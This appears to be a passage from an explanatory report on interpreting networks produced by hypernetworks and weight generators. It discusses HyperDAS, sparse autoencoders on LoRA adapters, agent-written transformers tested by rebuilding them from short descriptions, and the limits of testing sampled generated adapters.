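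Some researchers use hypernetworks to interpret other models. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork to find where a language model represents a concept, such as a person's birth year. The hypernetwork identifies the relevant tokens and constructs the directions in their activations that represent the concept. This can help explain the language model, but the hypernetwork is itself a trained transformer.

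### Studying a saved network

Researchers can save the weights a generator produces and study them like those of any other network. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to ordinary fine-tuned adapters. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features that researchers hope people can name. It uses many features, but only a few are active at once. The method needs only the adapted model's activations, so it would also work on a generated adapter.

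Two saved networks may even be easier to compare when they come from the same generator, because separately trained networks can have their neurons in different orders. A linear generator adds its patterns to fixed positions, so two of its networks differ only in how much of each pattern they contain. But a neuron may still play unrelated roles in different parts of the family, as the six-module example shows.

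A saved network can be hard to explain even when its generator was trained to produce simple networks. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained a hypernetwork with a penalty on complexity to produce small networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The networks used three algorithms. The researchers had expected only one of them, and had to work out all three from drawings of the connections.

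A language model can also write weights directly in program code, and the network can come with an explanation. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent built small transformers this way, without training. The agent is not a hypernetwork, because it chooses the weights by reasoning about what each should do. Its networks for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, answered every test question correctly. The smallest networks that made no errors on the examples available to the agent had a median of 166 parameters.

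Mehta and colleagues tested whether these networks are explainable by having the agent describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh copy of the agent, which saw only the description and the task, then rebuilt the network. The rebuilt networks for the 13 tasks were also fully accurate. They had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks the agent built without a description. The closeness in size between the rebuilt networks and the originals suggests that the descriptions conveyed the design and not just the task.

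This test allows for a long decoder, since the rebuilding agent already knows many standard algorithms and the 200 words can refer to them. It also worked partly because the agent had mostly built its networks from known algorithms. Its network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, repeats a simplified version of Euclid's method 1,000 times. Researchers could test a hypernetwork's output the same way, by describing a generated adapter in 200 words and checking whether someone could rebuild it from the description. A user's task description would probably fail this test, because it usually leaves out the method.

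### What another input might produce

Researchers who explain one generated adapter and find nothing wrong with it have learned how that adapter works, but the same generator may produce a very different network from another input. For example, the generator θ = 1 + 5·max(0, z − 2) produces a weight of 1 for every code z up to 2, so someone could study a thousand of those networks without discovering that the weight is 11 at z = 4.

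The adapter that Doc-to-LoRA generated from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." made the model worse at answering questions. Studying adapters made from factual passages would not have revealed this problem.

Testing more inputs helps only up to a point. If researchers draw 300 inputs at random and none leads to a faulty adapter, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one per cent of similar inputs would. This figure doesn't cover other kinds of input, or inputs chosen to cause a fault. Researchers also can't test every sentence people might type, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words.

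Studying the generator can establish facts about the entire family of networks it produces. In a linear generator, suppose P_0 contributes 0.5 to some weight and two other patterns contribute 0.1 and −0.2 per unit of their code numbers. If those numbers stay between −1 and 1, the weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the input. Repeating the calculation for every other weight gives a limit on how far the network can change, but it doesn't explain how any member of the family computes its answers.

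Some of the nonlinear systems also have few enough parts that people could examine each one. MoEGen mixes eight versions of a factor for each matrix, Zhyper adjusts 512 fixed pieces, and HyperThink chooses from 2,048 bias patterns. Researchers would still have to test combinations, because two parts that are harmless alone can have an effect together, as in the example with θ = −3 + 2z_1 + 2z_2.

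How much of this work is necessary depends on how people use the generator. A company that needs one adapter for one task can generate it, save it and delete the generator. Only the saved adapter and the base model then affect the answers, so the other networks the generator could have produced no longer matter. A service that generates a new adapter for every request has to keep the generator, which will go on producing adapters that nobody has studied. The service could save each adapter and investigate it if something goes wrong, but to prevent faults it needs automatic checks on each adapter or limits on what the generator can produce.
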